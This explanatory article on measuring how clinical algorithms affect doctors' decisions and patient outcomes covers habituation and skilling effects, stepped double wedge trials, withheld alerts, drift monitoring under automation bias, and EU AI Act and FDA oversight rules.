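In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define four effects of advice instead of one. The numbers below are for the knee hospital, where 60% of patients recover if doctors have never seen the adviser.

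| Effect | Comparison at a given time | Change in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Advice for the first time, against never | −2.5 points |
| Habituation | Advice all along, against advice for the first time | −7.5 points |
| Global | Advice all along, against never | −10 points |
| Skilling | Advice until now but not for this patient, against never | −6 points |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. Here, doctors new to the adviser follow it for only a quarter of their frailer patients, so a short pilot would find a quarter of the eventual harm. The skilling effect is the damage to the doctors' unaided decisions. The hold-out set with disillusioned doctors showed a harm of only 4 points because it measured the global effect minus the skilling effect.

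Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four with a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomises doctors rather than patients. Some doctors always have the advice, some never do, and the rest either start or stop at staggered dates. Researchers estimate the skilling effect by comparing doctors who have just stopped with doctors who have never had the advice. The colonoscopy researchers in Poland could not make this comparison, because every doctor in their study had been exposed to AI by the later period.

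Wang and Baiocchi also calculate how wrong patient-by-patient randomisation can be. In one of their models, doctors agree with the algorithm more often the more they have used it. Let $\mu$ be the share of cases in which the algorithm is right, $p$ the share in which doctors see its advice, and $\beta$ the extra agreement that comes with constant exposure. In a long trial, the estimate differs from the global effect by

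$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\,\beta.$$

Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time and doctors in a trial see its advice for half of their patients. The advice raises their agreement with the algorithm by 10 percentage points immediately and by another 20 with constant use. If doctors always had the advice, it would raise the share of correct decisions by 18 points, but the trial would show a gain of 12. For a group of patients in whom the algorithm is right only 30% of the time, always having the advice would lower that share by 12 points, but the trial would show a loss of 8. The trial would understate both the benefit and the harm because doctors saw the advice for only half of their patients.

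If doctors instead grow tired of a fairly good algorithm's mistakes and start to ignore it, the trial overstates the benefit. Without knowing how doctors adapt, researchers can't tell which way to correct the result.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* makes a similar argument about an experiment in Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. The paper used the real cases but simulated several judges who pay more attention to scores the more often they see them. Changing how the scored cases were divided among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These figures depend on the behaviour assumed for the simulated judges. The original researchers tested whether one case affected the next and found no sign of it. But their test reshuffled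 the cases without changing the share that came with a score, so it couldn't have detected a judge who responded to that share.

The double wedge has a drawback too, because it spreads the doctors over many small groups. In one set of simulations, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than patient-by-patient randomisation only with at least about 175 decision-makers if $\beta$ was 20 points, and about 3,700 if it was 5 points. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers. A smaller trial can randomise each doctor to always or never having the advice, much as the Kenyan trial did with clinical officers. This design gives a fair estimate of the global effect but can't separate the other three.

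Their review covered 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted afterwards. An AI tool screened the papers and extracted the data, and one of the two authors then checked its entries. She changed 36 of the entries on repeated use, so she didn't simply accept the tool's output. But errors get through this kind of check in other settings, and the count of 51 would be more reliable if someone had extracted the data for a sample of papers without seeing the AI's entries.

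The double wedge analysis also assumes that nobody updates the algorithm during the trial. A hospital that retrains its algorithm every few months would have to pause retraining for the trial or accept that the algorithm will change while it is being tested.

### Withholding a few alerts

If the hospital only wants to know whether a deployed model is still accurate, it can withhold a small random share of the alerts. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, 2022) tested this approach with models that tell doctors when a laboratory test is unnecessary because its result is predictable. When doctors cancel those tests, the results that were easiest to predict are missing from the records, so the model looks less accurate than it is. In their simulations, this made the measured AUC up to 20% too low.

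Their correction gives more weight to the tests whose alerts the system withheld at random. If the system withholds 5% of its alerts, each of those tests counts 20 times. The weighted AUC matched the true one on average for all three models. Because the computer selects which alerts to withhold, nobody has to guess why doctors ignored some of the others.

The estimate is imprecise when the hospital withholds few alerts. If a model raises 1,000 alerts and the hospital withholds 50, a 90% success rate among those 50 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Withholding these alerts harms patients only by causing an occasional needless blood test, so the hospital could withhold more. It couldn't safely do that with sepsis warnings. The corrected AUC also measures only the model's accuracy, not whether patients benefit from its alerts.

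### Adjusting for treatments that followed a prediction

If a hospital can't randomise anything, it has to rely on statistical adjustment. Suppose doctors arrange follow-up for 80% of the patients a model flags as likely to be readmitted. An analyst can count each of the other 20% five times to estimate what would happen to the whole flagged group without follow-up.

This works only if the patients without follow-up resemble the rest in every unrecorded way that matters. If a doctor skips follow-up because a patient has a capable daughter at home, the assumption fails, and no test on the same data will reveal it. The method also needs some patients of every kind to go without the treatment. At the knee hospital, no frail patient gets the programme, so there is nobody to count more heavily.

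*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* proposes a way to detect when a model's predictions get worse, using only patients who received standard care. The procedure keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions. If the model predicts a 20% risk, each patient who has the complication adds 0.8 and each patient who doesn't subtracts 0.2. The total stays near zero while the prediction is right. If the real risk rises to 30%, the total climbs by 0.1 per patient on average, and an alarm sounds once it passes a limit. The procedure still works if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons the records don't show, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time, because a constant bias doesn't look like a change.

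The paper simulated three levels of trust in the model. With no trust, treatment did not depend on the predictions. With calibrated trust, doctors treated patients at the same rate as their predicted risk. With excessive trust, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model erred mainly for the patients at highest risk, more trust substantially delayed the alarm, because those patients received extra treatment and had dropped out of the monitored group. When the errors were spread evenly across high and low risks, trust made little difference and may even have made the alarm come earlier.

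So the doctors who rely most on a model may be the last to find out that it has failed, at least if it fails for patients they treat on its advice. The remedies the paper mentions are to warn doctors against over-reliance and, where ethical, to randomise some patients to care without the model's recommendations.

More randomised data can make some of a model's failures slower to detect. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, simulated a model that predicts readmission and compared six monitoring procedures with a naive one that ignored the effect of treatment. Randomising follow-up meant that more patients received it than under doctors' ordinary choices. This sped up detection when the model went wrong for patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the model went wrong for the smaller group without. The naive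 procedure was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. It was fastest partly because doctors' responses to the model had already lowered its measured accuracy before anything went wrong.

The most sensitive of the procedures that adjusted for treatment checked whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised data, which makes it attractive for a hospital that can't run experiments. It still depends on the records containing all the relevant information that doctors have.

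### Choosing between the safeguards

| Safeguard | Path it blocks | Data needed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer locked before the advice appears | Advice to ratings | Both answers from each physician | Beliefs may already have shifted |
| Raters who have never used the adviser | Advice and past exposure to ratings | The same cases sent elsewhere | Outsiders differ in other ways and can share a mistake |
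| Random hold-out set | Advice to outcomes | Outcomes of patients treated without predictions | Exposed doctors treat the held-out patients |
| Doctors randomised, with staggered starts and stops | Advice to outcomes, including past exposure | Many doctors and a frozen model | Small groups, and doctors who talk to each other |
| Random withholding of alerts | Missing outcomes to measured accuracy | Results for the withheld alerts | Does not measure benefit |
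| Causal adjustment | Treatment to measured accuracy | Full records of treatments and reasons | Unrecorded reasons, and groups that all get one treatment |

The knee hospital would do best to combine outside raters with a hold-out set shared among several hospitals, some of which don't use the adviser. The raters would tell the hospital within weeks whether its own physicians' judgments had drifted. The hold-out set would take longer, but only it could show that the physicians had been wrong all along.

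### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses both automation bias and feedback loops, but the relevant rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to allow human oversight. *Article 14 human oversight* requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. It gives particular attention to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as the knee hospital's adviser does.

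Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. In the first Lahore trial, errors in the advice lowered the scores even of physicians trained in AI. The nudge in the second Lahore trial helped, but it gave a warning about each case, which is more than general awareness. The quoted provision doesn't require providers to show that users reject wrong advice. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. For example, a hospital that gives its doctors four minutes per patient can cause considerable automation bias even when the product is properly labelled.

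Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This risk is similar to that of retraining on assisted ratings. But the article prescribes no method, so a provider doesn't have to keep a hold-out set or collect ratings made without the advice. It also applies more clearly to a system that updates itself than to one that a developer retrains and releases as a new version.

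The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation moved the start of the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as education and employment. For AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would apply to a hospital adviser that counts as part of a device.

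Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for these plans but must publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be a good place to ask providers how they separate a model's accuracy from its effect on patients.

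### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators issued principles of good machine learning practice. The principles call for developers to monitor deployed models and control the risks of retraining, but they are not binding and don't specify a comparison group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the FDA's guidance on monitoring is mainly about predictive performance. At the knee hospital, predictive performance improved while patients did worse.

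The agency's scientists understand the difficulty, since several of them co-wrote both monitoring papers by Feng's group. But those papers are research, and manufacturers don't have to use their methods.

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. These reports can reveal a dramatic failure, but they are badly suited to detecting advice that lowers a group's recovery rate from 50% to 30%. Half of the frailer patients did poorly even in the intensive programme, so one patient's stiff knee would not give a surgeon reason to suspect the software.
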